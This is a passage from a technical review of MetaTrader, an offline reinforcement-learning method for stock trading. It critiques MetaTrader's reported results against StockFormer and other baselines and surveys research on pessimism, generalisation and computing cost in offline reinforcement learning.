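| IQL | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| SARL | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 1.03 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| StockFormer | 1.24 | 1.20 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| MetaTrader | 1.44 | 1.35 | 0.28 | 1.30 | 1.11 | 0.31 |

MetaTrader's cumulative return was 16% higher than StockFormer's in China and 33% higher in the United States. Final wealth differed less because it includes the starting capital. An investor using MetaTrader would have ended with 9% more money in China (244 against 224 for every 100 invested) and 16% more in the United States.

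Only SARL and MetaTrader earned more than the NASDAQ index, and only MetaTrader had a higher Sharpe ratio. CQL and IQL did worse than the index on all three measures, so their caution about actions missing from the training data was not enough for good trading results.

The number of training runs is uncertain. The main table gives averages over 10 random seeds for the reinforcement-learning methods, but the text gives only "at least 3". The supplement lists exactly the same averages and standard deviations on the Chinese stocks, such as 1.44 ± 0.07 for MetaTrader and 1.24 ± 0.10 for StockFormer, as the results of three seeds. The standard error of the difference is about 0.04 with ten seeds and 0.07 with three. MetaTrader's lead of 0.20 is well above either, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in training. The forecasting methods have a single figure each, with no measure of spread.

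The published table also appears to swap the two returns for Relational Ranking, another forecasting model. It lists 0.79 in China and −0.13 in the United States, while the extended version lists −0.13 in China and 0.79 in the United States. The earlier results in *StockFormer*, −0.01 in China and 0.96 in the United States, are closer to the extended version. The swap doesn't affect MetaTrader's rank.

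### Yearly finetuning, more stocks and later prices

Yuan and colleagues also ran a test closer to how a trader might use the system. They divided the three years into three equal periods and finetuned each model on the period just finished before testing it on the next. In another test, they expanded the Chinese pool to 587 stocks. In the supplement, they also tested on Chinese prices from May 2022 to May 2024, with training data that still ended in 2018.

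| Test | Index return | StockFormer return | MetaTrader return | StockFormer Sharpe | MetaTrader Sharpe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI, yearly finetuning | 0.08 | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.37 | 1.61 |
| NASDAQ, yearly finetuning | 0.99 | 1.26 | 1.58 | 1.03 | 1.47 |
| 587 Chinese stocks | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| CSI, 2022–2024 | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

MetaTrader came first in all four tests. The 2022–2024 result is especially useful because it comes from different years, in which the market fell.

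Yearly finetuning raised MetaTrader's return by 0.40 in China and StockFormer's by 0.22. In the United States, it raised both returns by 0.28, so only the Chinese results suggest that MetaTrader's finetuning works better than StockFormer's.

A wider pool of stocks makes the learning problem harder, because the agent must choose an order for every stock. It also lowered returns sharply. FinRL-SAC, a standard version of SAC for trading, gained 83% with 88 stocks and lost 11% with 587. The comparison on 587 stocks leaves out CQL, IQL and FactorVAE. The paper does not report how much results varied between runs, either for this test or for the one on later prices.

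### Removing one component at a time

Yuan and colleagues tested most components with yearly finetuning on the 88 Chinese stocks, where the full method returned 1.84.

| Version | Return | Sharpe |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.84 | 1.61 |
| Ordinary target in the first stage | 1.68 | 1.49 |
| Minimum of five Q-networks in the first stage | 1.49 | 1.38 |
| Mean of five Q-networks in the first stage | 1.39 | 1.29 |
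| No transformed data | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| Finetuning without the bilevel update | 1.78 | 1.57 |
| Transformed data kept during finetuning | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| StockFormer with yearly finetuning | 1.46 | 1.37 |

Transformed data seem to help mainly through the worst-case target. Without them, the return is 1.66, and the target is the ordinary one because the recorded day is the only candidate. Training on transformed sequences with the ordinary target gives 1.68, while taking the lowest target over the transformed days gives 1.84. Using five Q-networks on recorded next days did worse than SAC's ordinary target, whether the target used their minimum or their mean.

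Each transformation had little effect by itself. Reversal alone gave 1.67, inversion 1.69 and downsampling 1.73, and inversion and reversal together gave 1.77. These are averages over three seeds, and the standard deviation between runs was about 0.03 to 0.04 for similar versions, so the gains from reversal and inversion alone could be noise. Each added transformation also makes the target more pessimistic, so the rise from 1.66 to 1.84 could come from more varied market conditions, lower value estimates or both.

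The bilevel update in the finetuning stage raised the return from 1.78 to 1.84 in China and from 1.41 to 1.58 in the United States. The comparison may be unfair, because the version without the bilevel update applies the inner-step gradients directly to the model, and Yuan and colleagues do not state which learning rate they used for it. If they kept the inner learning rate, that version trained at a tenth of the full method's rate.

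In another result from the supplement, the finetuning stage appears more important than the first stage. The figures below come from the standard test on Chinese stocks, before and after finetuning on 2018 data.

| Method | Before finetuning | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| IQL | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| StockFormer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| MetaTrader | 1.27 | 1.44 |

Before finetuning, MetaTrader led StockFormer by only 0.04, although it had already completed the stage with transformed data and worst-case targets. The other 0.16 of its lead appeared during finetuning, which uses neither. The first stage may still matter if it produces a model that learns more from recent data, as MAML is designed to do. Finetuning may also remove excessive pessimism left from the first stage. Applying MetaTrader's finetuning procedure to a trained StockFormer policy would help separate the effects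 of the two stages, but Yuan and colleagues do not report such a test.

Keeping transformed data during finetuning cut the return in China from 1.84 to 0.84, well below the 1.44 that MetaTrader earned without yearly updates. In the United States, the return fell from 1.58 to 1.24. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the transformed data may not match recent market patterns. They do not specify whether this version also used worst-case targets during finetuning. If it did, the policy would still have been pessimistic during the test.

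Even without transformed data, MetaTrader's return was 1.66, which is 0.20 above StockFormer's. That is slightly more than half of the full lead of 0.38. Bilevel finetuning might explain about 0.06 of the 0.20, and the rest could come from the first stage's bilevel update or some other difference in training.

Yuan and colleagues did rule out the simple explanation that MetaTrader earns a higher return because it takes more gradient steps. Training StockFormer for 70,000 steps, twice as many as MetaTrader, gave a return of 1.26 in the standard Chinese test, and 2.24 million steps gave 1.28, both well below MetaTrader's 1.44. However, the extra steps used StockFormer's usual data, so this control does not show how StockFormer would perform if trained on the transformed data.

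### Why StockFormer's return was halved

StockFormer did much better in its original tests than in the MetaTrader paper. *StockFormer* reports returns of 2.47 in China and 1.71 in the United States, averaged over three seeds, while the MetaTrader paper reports 1.24 and 0.98 for the same method. Both papers use pools of 88 Chinese and 86 American stocks. The MetaTrader test covers the original period plus another 57 trading days in China and 63 in the United States, up to April 2022.

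The additional days cannot explain the Chinese result. For the return to fall from 2.47 to 1.24, a portfolio that started at 100 and reached 347 by the end of the original test would have to drop to 224, a loss of 35%. The maximum drawdown would then be at least 35%, but Yuan and colleagues report 31% for StockFormer. Their version must therefore have already earned less during the original period. Both figures are averages over several runs, but the spread between runs is far too small to account for the gap.

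The CSI-300 index's return fell from 0.24 to 0.08 over the extra days, a loss of about 13% in value. If the original StockFormer portfolio had fallen by the same percentage, its return would have been about 2.02, which is higher than MetaTrader's 1.44 in the standard test and 1.84 with yearly finetuning.

Yuan and colleagues do not explain the change. It could come from a different transaction cost, a change in the code or a different way of choosing the final model. The comparison is still fair if StockFormer and MetaTrader ran under the same new conditions. But a baseline's return can halve between two papers from the same group, so such results depend heavily on details of the set-up. Those details could change the return by several times MetaTrader's lead of 0.20.

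### Worst-case training did not give the smallest losses

MetaTrader, which is trained on worst cases and so might be expected to lose less in bad periods, had the smallest maximum drawdown among the reinforcement-learning methods in the standard test. FactorVAE's drawdown was smaller in both markets, at 17% against MetaTrader's 28% in China and 26% against 31% in the United States. With yearly finetuning, MetaTrader's drawdown in China fell to 20%, still above FactorVAE's 17% without yearly updates.

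The index also had smaller drawdowns than MetaTrader in several tests. On the NASDAQ, the index's drawdown was 28% and MetaTrader's was 31%. The corresponding figures were 29% and 37% with 587 Chinese stocks, and 32% and 44% from 2022 to 2024. MetaTrader's advantage in these tests was its higher return.

An investor could limit losses by putting only part of the money in MetaTrader and keeping the rest in cash. In China, putting about 60% in MetaTrader would have reduced the drawdown to roughly FactorVAE's 17%, but it would also have reduced the annual return from 35% to about 21%, below FactorVAE's 25%. MetaTrader does better in the same calculation for the United States, returning about 27% a year compared with FactorVAE's 24%.

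The fixed trading rule in the MetaTrader comparison may also put FactorVAE at a disadvantage, because the rule picks only the stock with the highest forecast and does not use FactorVAE's estimate of how uncertain each forecast is. In their own test on Chinese stocks in 2019 and 2020, Duan and colleagues held 50 stocks in equal amounts and replaced at most five a day. They beat the CSI-300 index by 15.3% a year, after accounting for fees, trading suspensions and daily price limits. Choosing stocks with a deduction for uncertainty raised this to 16.3%.

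A simple method with no reinforcement learning can limit losses too. *StockFormer* includes a minimum-variance portfolio, which spreads money across assets to keep risk low. The portfolio's maximum drawdown in the original test was 13% in China and 26% in the United States, although its returns were only 0.11 and 0.59. Yuan and colleagues leave this method out of their comparison.

### How much three years of prices can show

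Averaging over more seeds makes the results less dependent on luck in training, but every seed trades in the same three years. If daily returns are independent, a Sharpe ratio measured over three years has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$. Differences between two methods are more precise when their portfolios rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is about

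$$0.58\times\sqrt{2(1-0.9)}\approx0.26.$$

MetaTrader's Sharpe ratio was 0.15 higher than StockFormer's in China and 0.18 higher in the United States, both less than one standard error. With yearly finetuning, the differences were 0.24 and 0.44, and the larger is about 1.7 standard errors. The later Chinese test adds independent evidence but covers only two years. MetaTrader consistently ranked first, which is encouraging, but three years of prices are too few to show how large its advantage is.

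The component tests use the same test period as the main results, which adds a risk of selection. Yuan and colleagues describe training and test sets but no separate validation period for choosing between designs. If they chose the final version because it did best from 2019 to 2022, its return in those years would tend to overstate its later performance. The test on prices from 2022 to 2024 avoids this problem if they fixed the design before running it.

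Other trading studies show how serious selection bias can be. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) corrects Sharpe ratios for the number of strategies tried. Holding all the stocks in equal amounts scored 0.97 and was the only approach to pass the 0.95 significance level, while no active rule scored above 0.32. Those rules were market-neutral and so gave up the general rise in share prices, which means the result does not apply directly to MetaTrader. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) cites a survey of 167 studies of reinforcement learning for trading that found such evaluation weaknesses widespread. It develops its own rule on 24 stocks and then tests it unchanged on 82 others. This is a stricter check than MetaTrader's 587-stock test, which expands the original pool.

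### Which stocks entered the test, and at what prices

Both stock pools contain only companies that traded on more than 98% of the training days since January 2011. This filter uses no information from the test years, but the lists of index members might. For example, if a company joined the CSI-300 in 2021 because its value had tripled, including it in the pool in 2019 would inflate the returns. Yuan and colleagues do not give the dates of their membership lists.

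This problem is called survivorship bias, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading* (2026) lists it as a limitation of its own test on large American companies with complete price histories. It affects comparisons with the index more than comparisons between methods that trade the same stocks. In China, every reinforcement-learning method in the standard test earned at least 58% while the index earned 8%, which is consistent with a favourable pool of stocks. The much lower returns with 587 stocks also fit this explanation, though the harder learning problem could have lowered them too.

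Holding the same 88 stocks in equal amounts would show how much of the return came from the choice of stocks. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) uses an equal-weighted NASDAQ-100 fund as its benchmark because its agent can put at most 2% of its money in any one stock, so an index dominated by a few large companies would be a poor comparison.

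The assumption that every order trades at the closing price is also optimistic. A real trader cannot wait for the final price and still be sure of trading at it, and a large order may move the price. In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026), changing only the order-execution rules often changed which trading agents ranked first in a simulated market with two assets. Rankings were more stable with more assets, which is reassuring for a test with 88 stocks. Small differences between methods could still depend on how often each one trades, which Yuan and colleagues do not report.

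### Later comparisons and replication

There appears to be no independent replication of MetaTrader, which Yuan and colleagues published only in March 2026. One later paper, *Self-supervised Clipped-objective Reinforcement Leaning Framework for Risk-aware Portfolio Management* (2026), reports a 32-fold improvement in the annual Sharpe ratio on the CSI-300 over a method it calls "MetaTrader". An improvement that large is possible only if that method's ratio was close to zero, but Yuan and colleagues' version scored 1.35 on its 88 stocks.

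The comparison may concern a different method. Niu, Li and Li (2022) had already used the name MetaTrader for a portfolio system that combines reinforcement learning with imitation of expert trading strategies. That system is unrelated to the worst-case targets and bilevel update described here, so its results are not evidence for or against them.

A replication could start from the code, pretrained networks and Chinese price data that Gao, Wang and Yang released for StockFormer. Running the original StockFormer on both test periods would show why its return halved. The same experiment could also include the equal-weighted portfolio and a version of MetaTrader whose first stage uses ordinary updates on the transformed data.

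## When pessimistic values help generalisation and when they harm it

MetaTrader's worst-case target raised its returns, but keeping the transformed data during finetuning cut them by more than half. Researchers disagree about whether pessimistic value estimates help a policy in conditions absent from its data. One view is that pessimism should be mild, because a critic that assigns low values to everything unfamiliar also undervalues good decisions missing from the dataset. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue instead that the pattern of pessimism matters more than its amount. Part of the disagreement arises because "generalisation" can mean either choosing well among unrecorded actions or acting well in an environment the agent has never seen.

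### Mild caution about nearby actions

IQL never evaluates the critic at an unrecorded action, so it cannot identify a slightly different action that would do better. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, allow such actions within limits. They start from a result about how one training step on a recorded action changes the critic's value for a nearby action. If the step is small, the change is roughly what training on the nearby action itself would have produced, with an error that grows with the distance between the two.

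Their method, DMG, considers actions within a distance $\epsilon_a$ of a recorded one and gives their values only part of the weight in the target:

$$y=r+\gamma\Big[\lambda\max_{a'\ \text{near the data}}Q(s',a')+(1-\lambda)\max_{a'\ \text{in the data}}Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the best recorded action has a value of 10 and the critic overrates a nearby one at 12. With $\lambda=0.25$, the target uses a next value of 10.5.

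If the critic is right about nearby actions, DMG's policy is at least as good in every recorded state as the best policy that uses only recorded actions. If the critic is wrong about them, its values exceed those based on recorded actions alone by at most

$$\frac{\lambda\,\epsilon_a K\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

where $K$ limits how sharply Q-values change with the action. For $\gamma=0.99$, $K=1$ and $\epsilon_a=0.01$, the limit is 0.99 at $\lambda=1$ and about 0.25 at $\lambda=0.25$. Mao and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as reducing the discount factor through which errors spread, from $\gamma$ to $\lambda\gamma$. Their bound shows a weaker effect. A smaller $\lambda$ lets less error in at each step, but an error that has reached the value of a recorded action still spreads at the full discount factor.

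All of this assumes that the environment stays the same. Weltevrede and colleagues group DMG with adversarial data splitting as methods that improve behaviour at the edges of the data within one environment. We can therefore learn little from DMG's results about how much caution suits a changed market.

### Imitation did better on new game levels

Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents in new environments using Procgen, a collection of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. Agents learned from recorded play on 200 levels of each game and then played 100 other levels. Behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions, scored higher than CQL, IQL and BCQ (an older method that keeps the policy close to recorded actions). An agent that had learned online scored higher than all four.

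Copying the recorded player is hard to beat when that player is an expert, but it also came first when half of the data came from a player that scored only half as well as the expert. When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on a single level with the same kind of mixture, the offline methods matched or beat copying on most games. The offline methods therefore seem to struggle with learning from many levels at once.

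This is weaker evidence against pessimism than it first appears. With the mixed data, the gap between scores on training levels and new levels was similar for all the methods, so CQL and IQL did worse on new levels largely because they had learned the training levels less well. Recording data from more levels improved every method's results on new ones, but recording more data alone did not. In a separate test, where agents followed written shopping instructions on a simulated website, copying again beat CQL and BCQ.

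*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation. Unlabelled records from several environments are indistinguishable from records of one average environment, so an offline method learns the best policy for that average. In the paper's example, two environments share the same three actions. Each environment's data come mostly from a different outer action, which has a reward of 1 there but −1 in the other environment, where it was never recorded. The middle action has an average reward of 0.5 across the two environments, but the data include it only from the environment where its reward is 0. A method trained on the pooled data therefore chooses the outer actions and gets an average reward of zero.

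Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why imitation can transfer better, since a copied policy does not depend on estimated rewards. Their example does not support this explanation, because a policy copied from the pooled data would also choose the outer actions almost every time and earn about zero.

When the labels are available, pessimism and transfer are compatible. Wang and colleagues' method, PERM, evaluates each policy pessimistically in every recorded environment and picks the policy with the highest average estimate. The bound on that policy's shortfall in new environments has two terms. One shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of environments $n$, and the other depends on how well each environment's data cover the best policy's actions. More records from the same environments reduce only the second term, which fits the Procgen finding. The guarantee applies only to new environments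 from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so it would not cover a market unlike any in the data.

### Two theorems about symmetric pessimism

Weltevrede and colleagues study problems with a symmetry, a change to the state that leaves the optimal Q-values the same. In their main example, the shoulder of a two-jointed robot arm sits at a point on a circle, and the hand must reach the centre. Rotating the whole scene changes the coordinates but not the best torques for the joints. The agent trains with the shoulder at four points 90 degrees apart and must then reach the centre from any angle.

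To isolate the effect of pessimism, they give a neural network a fixed list of pessimistic Q-values and train it to reproduce them. The level of pessimism $\eta$ is the largest gap between a true value and its pessimistic version. Their first theorem makes these assumptions:

- The network is infinitely wide, varies smoothly with its parameters, and trains until it fits the values exactly.
- It trains on the states that the best policy visits in the training environments, and every state that policy visits in the test environments is a symmetric copy of one of them.
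- The pessimistic values are the same in training states that are symmetric copies of each other.
- In every training state, the best action keeps a higher value than any inferior action, by at least a certain margin.

Under these assumptions, always choosing the action with the highest value is optimal in the test environments with high probability, however large $\eta$ is. The required margin depends on the network, the data, the true values, the desired probability and how far a test angle can be from the nearest training angle. Going from four training angles to eight would cut that distance from 45 to 22.5 degrees and roughly halve one factor in the margin.

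The second theorem states that milder pessimism can generalise worse. For some problems, two sets of pessimistic values, one far more pessimistic than the other, both produce optimal behaviour in training. With high probability, only the more pessimistic set also produces optimal behaviour in testing.

The proof uses a task in which the agent starts at some angle on a circle. One action ends the episode with a reward, and the other two do nothing. The table shows the milder set for a reward of 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\eta=1$. At every angle, the true value is 1 for the action that ends the episode and 0.9 for each of the other two.

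| Starting angle | Ending the episode | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (training) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 90° (training) | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 180° (training) | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 270° (training) | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 45° (test) | 1 | 0.4 | 1.11 |

None of the training values is too high, and ending the episode always has the highest value. But the pessimistic reductions follow a pattern that rotates with the starting angle, and a very wide network approximately continues that pattern between the training angles. As a result, its estimate for the third action at 45 degrees is too high, at 1.11, and the agent chooses that action at every step and never collects the reward.

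The milder set is mild only compared with the other one. In this example, the third action overtakes the first only when $\eta$ exceeds about 0.48 plus an allowance for the network's deviation from the pattern, so the theorem does not show that a very slight asymmetry causes harm.

The first proof also has a gap. It needs a limit on the size of the pessimistic values but uses the size of the true values as that limit, which fails if the true value is 1 and the pessimistic one is −10. The required margin could therefore grow with the pessimism after all, although extra pessimism may also widen the best action's lead. The second proof relies on the same step.

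### Results with the rotating arm

Weltevrede and colleagues then tested both kinds of pessimism on the arm, using networks of ordinary size and nine possible combinations of torques. The symmetric version subtracted $\eta$ from the value of every action except the best. The asymmetric version subtracted 0.01 from the same values and also made two of them vary with the shoulder's angle. The table gives average returns over 50 runs, out of a maximum of about 1.

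| Level of pessimism $\eta$ | Symmetric, new angles | Asymmetric, training angles | Asymmetric, new angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

At a pessimism of 0.01, the symmetric and asymmetric versions are identical by design. Symmetric pessimism of 10 did much better at new angles than asymmetric pessimism of 0.1, which is consistent with the second theorem. The result for asymmetric pessimism of 10 is less informative about transfer because that policy had already failed at the training angles.

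Increasing symmetric pessimism improved the test return, probably because the experiment defines it as subtracting $\eta$ from the value of every inferior action. This widens the best action's lead by $\eta$, and the first theorem requires such a lead. A worst-case target can easily lower the best action's value as well, but the experiment did not test this.

### Consistency losses during policy extraction

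In practice, an offline agent has to learn its values from data, and its pessimism will be uneven if the data are. If the dataset contains expert play at one angle and careless play at another, the critic will probably be more pessimistic about good actions at the second angle. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore use data augmentation to enforce the symmetry between angles.

The usual approach treats altered copies as additional training data, as S4RL does. A consistency loss trains on the original data and adds a penalty when the network's outputs for an observation $o$ and its altered copy $T(o)$ differ:

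$$L=L_{\text{original}}(o)+c\,\|f(o)-f(T(o))\|^2.$$

For the actor, $f$ scores each action and $c$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty makes the two outputs match even when both are wrong. This is consistent with the theorems, in which very inaccurate values do no harm if they are symmetric and still rank the best action first. Weltevrede and colleagues apply the loss during policy extraction, the step in which the actor learns from the critic, because only the actor makes decisions once the policy is deployed.

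They tested this with ten recorded episodes from a single shoulder position and copies rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. The poor data came from a player that acted randomly 60% of the time, and the mixed data were half expert and half poor. The table shows IQL's average return at new angles over 20 runs.

| Data | No augmentation | Rotated copies, critic only | Rotated copies, actor only | Consistency loss, actor only |
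|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Poor | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Augmenting only the critic did not help. The actor learned from the critic only at the original angle, so it did not benefit from better value estimates at other angles.

The consistency loss had a much smaller advantage with CQL, where Weltevrede and colleagues applied it to the Q-values. It scored 0.96 against 0.89 for rotated copies on expert data and 0.78 against 0.76 on mixed data, and both methods scored 0.60 on poor data. The consistency loss also had an extra setting, $c$, tuned for each dataset, while the other settings came from tuning without augmentation. The strongest evidence for the consistency loss is therefore IQL's results on the mixed and poor data in this one task.

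### What symmetry implies for the lowest of several targets

Weltevrede and colleagues did not study markets or minimum targets, so any conclusion about MetaTrader drawn from their work is an inference. MetaTrader's three transformations are not symmetries in their sense. A trader should buy a stock before it rises but not before it falls, and a consistency loss between a recorded market and its inverted copy would train the policy to ignore that difference. Taking the minimum at least allows the two markets to have different values.

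Trading has some real symmetries. If the stocks are listed in a different order, the trader should still make the same trade in each stock. If rewards are percentage returns and fees are proportional, doubling every price and the cash balance doesn't change the best number of shares to trade. Inversion, reversal and downsampling work the same way whatever the order of the stocks or the unit of price. The minimum value over the transformed days should therefore preserve these symmetries if the critic already has them, apart from noise in the sampled actions. Adding a consistency loss for reordered stocks to the actor's training would be sensible.

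The first theorem's condition on the best action is harder to meet. In the earlier example with one recorded and one inverted day, buying 100 shares had the highest ordinary target, but buying none had the highest worst-case target. If the recorded market determines which action is best, taking the minimum ranks the wrong action first, and symmetry cannot correct this. But buying none may be the right choice if the inverted market could really occur. Whether this pessimism helps therefore depends on how plausible the altered markets are.

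The failure of critic-only augmentation does not directly apply to MetaTrader, because its actor also trains on the transformed sequences. Taking the minimum produced most of the gain in Yuan and colleagues' tests. It changes only the critic's targets, but it can affect the actor wherever the actor learns from the critic.

### The policy's errors on unfamiliar states

Park and colleagues measured how much a policy's errors in unfamiliar states limit its performance. They compared each policy's actions with those of an expert policy on three sets of states: recorded states used in training, recorded states held out of training, and states the policy itself visited. They then let IQL agents keep learning from new experience in six tasks. In many of these tasks, only the error on visited states fell. That error was also the best predictor of the return.

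Murphy cites this work for the claim that generalising to new states is the main bottleneck in offline reinforcement learning, but Park and colleagues say only that it is "often" the main one. In a large maze with sparse rewards, for example, the choice of value-learning method mattered more than how the actor learned from the critic.

In most other tasks, policy extraction mattered more. Park and colleagues compared weighted copying of recorded actions, which IQL uses, with a method like TD3+BC, which raises the policy's Q-values directly. With the same critic, the direct method was at least about as good in 15 of 16 comparisons. For a walking robot with exploratory data and IQL's critic, the direct method scored 191 and weighted copying scored 99. Weighted copying cannot go beyond the range of recorded actions, and a few records can dominate it, since a record with a weight of $e^{10}$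 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of $e^2$.

Their advice for collecting data is to cover more states, even at the cost of worse actions. Adding noise to an expert's actions during data collection generally improved the final policy. They also propose adjusting each action while the policy is in use:

$$a\leftarrow a+\beta\nabla_aQ(s,a).$$

This method moves the action in the direction that raises its Q-value fastest, and it improved on plain IQL in many of the eight tasks tested. It relies on the critic in unfamiliar states, so it might achieve little if the critic lowers the value of every unfamiliar action.

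These tests used new states in the same environment. A robot's mistakes can take it into unfamiliar states, but a small trader's mistakes change only the account. The trader meets unfamiliar market states when the market changes, and transformed data are one way to cover more of those states.

### Bayesian methods without explicit conservatism

Bayesian methods choose the policy with the best average return across many plausible models of the environment, rather than the best worst-case return. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the benefit with a choice between two slot machines over 100 plays. The data cover only one machine, which pays 1 with probability 0.5. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty never tries the other machine, while a Bayesian agent tries it briefly and then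 keeps to whichever seems better.

Suppose the trial takes ten plays and identifies the better machine correctly. If the unknown machine pays out 10% of the time, the Bayesian agent earns 46 on average and the cautious one earns 50. If it pays out 90% of the time, the Bayesian agent averages 90 and the cautious one still averages 50. The Bayesian agent's advantage depends on being able to experiment safely after training, which a doctor or a trader with a large position may not be able to do.

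Ni and colleagues' method, NEUBAY, trains 100 models and simulates long sequences of steps with one model at a time. Long simulations reduce overestimation because the target relies less on bootstrapping. For a simulation of $H$ steps, the target is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\hat r_{j+1}+\gamma^H Q(\hat h_H,\hat a_H),$$

where $\hat r$ is a simulated reward and $\hat h_H$ is the history at the end of the simulation. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error in the final Q-value keeps 95% of its size after 5 steps and 8% after 256. NEUBAY stops a simulation when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. This is still a form of caution, although it does not lower any value directly.

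The table compares NEUBAY with the best cautious model-based method on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best cautious model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit object manipulation, 6 datasets | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze, 6 datasets | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY set a new best score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 medium-quality ones with moderate coverage. On medium-quality data with narrow coverage, it was among the best on only 3 of 15.

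Adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY shows how much the best level of caution varies. On D4RL locomotion, a moderate penalty left the average almost unchanged at 80.4, and the strongest one lowered it to 57.4. But on medium-quality data for the hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Stopping simulations earlier, at the 90th percentile of the models' disagreement on the data, reduced the locomotion average from 80.1 to 22.5 because the critic badly overestimated values. Removing the agent's memory, which it needs to adapt during use, lowered that average only to 75.8. The long simulations therefore seem to explain more of NEUBAY's locomotion results than adaptation does.

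*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also avoids an uncertainty penalty. Its method, PSPO, draws from ten models and gives each model $T$ a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta F(T)}$. The score $F(T)$ is the average squared difference between the critic's values and the targets calculated with that model, so PSPO favours models whose targets are close to the critic's values.

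Favouring models whose targets match the critic's values could reinforce the critic's mistakes. Suppose the critic values every action in a batch at 12 when the true value is 10. One model gives targets of 12, and another gives the correct 10. At Lin and colleagues' setting of $\beta=1$, the model with targets of 12 gets 98% of the probability.

PSPO limits such damage by keeping its policy close to the recorded behaviour, rather than by using pessimistic value estimates. Removing the restriction on the policy lowered the scores in all 18 combinations of robot and dataset, by 5% to 79%.

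Over those 18 datasets, PSPO averaged 91.2, Guo and colleagues' method 88.2 and DMG 81.5. PSPO's lead over Guo and colleagues' method is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.029 suggests, because that figure matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.06. RRPI also came close to PSPO, averaging 89.1 in its own tests, although it always uses the worst of its models. Like the earlier locomotion scores, these averages do not show which approach would cope better with a changed environment.

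Lin and colleagues also tested PSPO on selling a currency within a fixed period, using data in which 80% of the decisions were to hold. PSPO earned more than IQL and several cautious model-based methods, and its earnings were steadier. The simulated exchange rate was highly random but followed a single type of process, so this test did not include a market change either.

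## Stability and computing cost

Worst-case targets and bilevel updates add a lot of arithmetic to each training step. In its first stage, MetaTrader needs about 35 times as many gradient calculations per update as ordinary training on the same data, yet it took only a third longer to train than StockFormer. With larger networks, the extra arithmetic would probably slow training more. Stability is the harder problem because each trial step uses targets that keep changing, and Yuan and colleagues call training instability unresolved.

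### Counting the work in one update

Each first-stage update draws 32 batches of 32 transitions, or 1,024 transitions in total. On each batch, MetaTrader takes one trial step for each of its three networks (two critics and the actor), which makes 96 trial steps. It then evaluates each of the 32 sets of temporary networks on all 32 batches. This takes 1,024 evaluations with three losses each, or 3,072 losses in total.

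Some algebra makes this cheaper than it sounds. For any one trial step, the 32 outer losses add up to a single loss over all 1,024 transitions, so each network needs 32 large passes instead of 1,024 small ones. The Hessian factor in the outer gradient depends only on the batch that produced the trial step. If $g_{ij}$ is the gradient of temporary network $j$ on batch $i$, then

$$\sum_i (I-aH_j)\,g_{ij}=(I-aH_j)\sum_i g_{ij},$$

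so one Hessian-vector product serves all 32 batches.

A worst-case target takes eight target-network evaluations instead of two, because it requires running both target networks on each of the four next states. Because the target depends on the target networks and the current policy, not on the temporary critics, a program can calculate it once per transition and reuse it to assess all the temporary critics. This takes 8,192 evaluations per update, compared with 262,144 if the program recalculated the target for every pair of batches.

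The table shows the number of gradient calculations for one network, where one unit is the gradient for one transition. A Hessian-vector product is assumed to take as much computation as two gradients.

| Part of the update | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Trial steps | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Judging the trial steps | 32,768 | 1,024 |
| Hessian-vector products | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Total | 35,840 | 4,096 |

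An ordinary update on 1,024 transitions takes 1,024 units of computation. The first stage uses a lot of computation, 91% of it to evaluate every trial step on every batch.

Computing the outer gradient also takes memory, since the program must keep the intermediate results of each trial step until it has differentiated through them. If each network had a million parameters, the 96 temporary copies alone would take about 384 megabytes. Processing one batch's trial steps at a time and adding up the results would cut this to 12 megabytes and give exactly the same gradient, but less of the computation would run in parallel.

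### Why training took only a third longer

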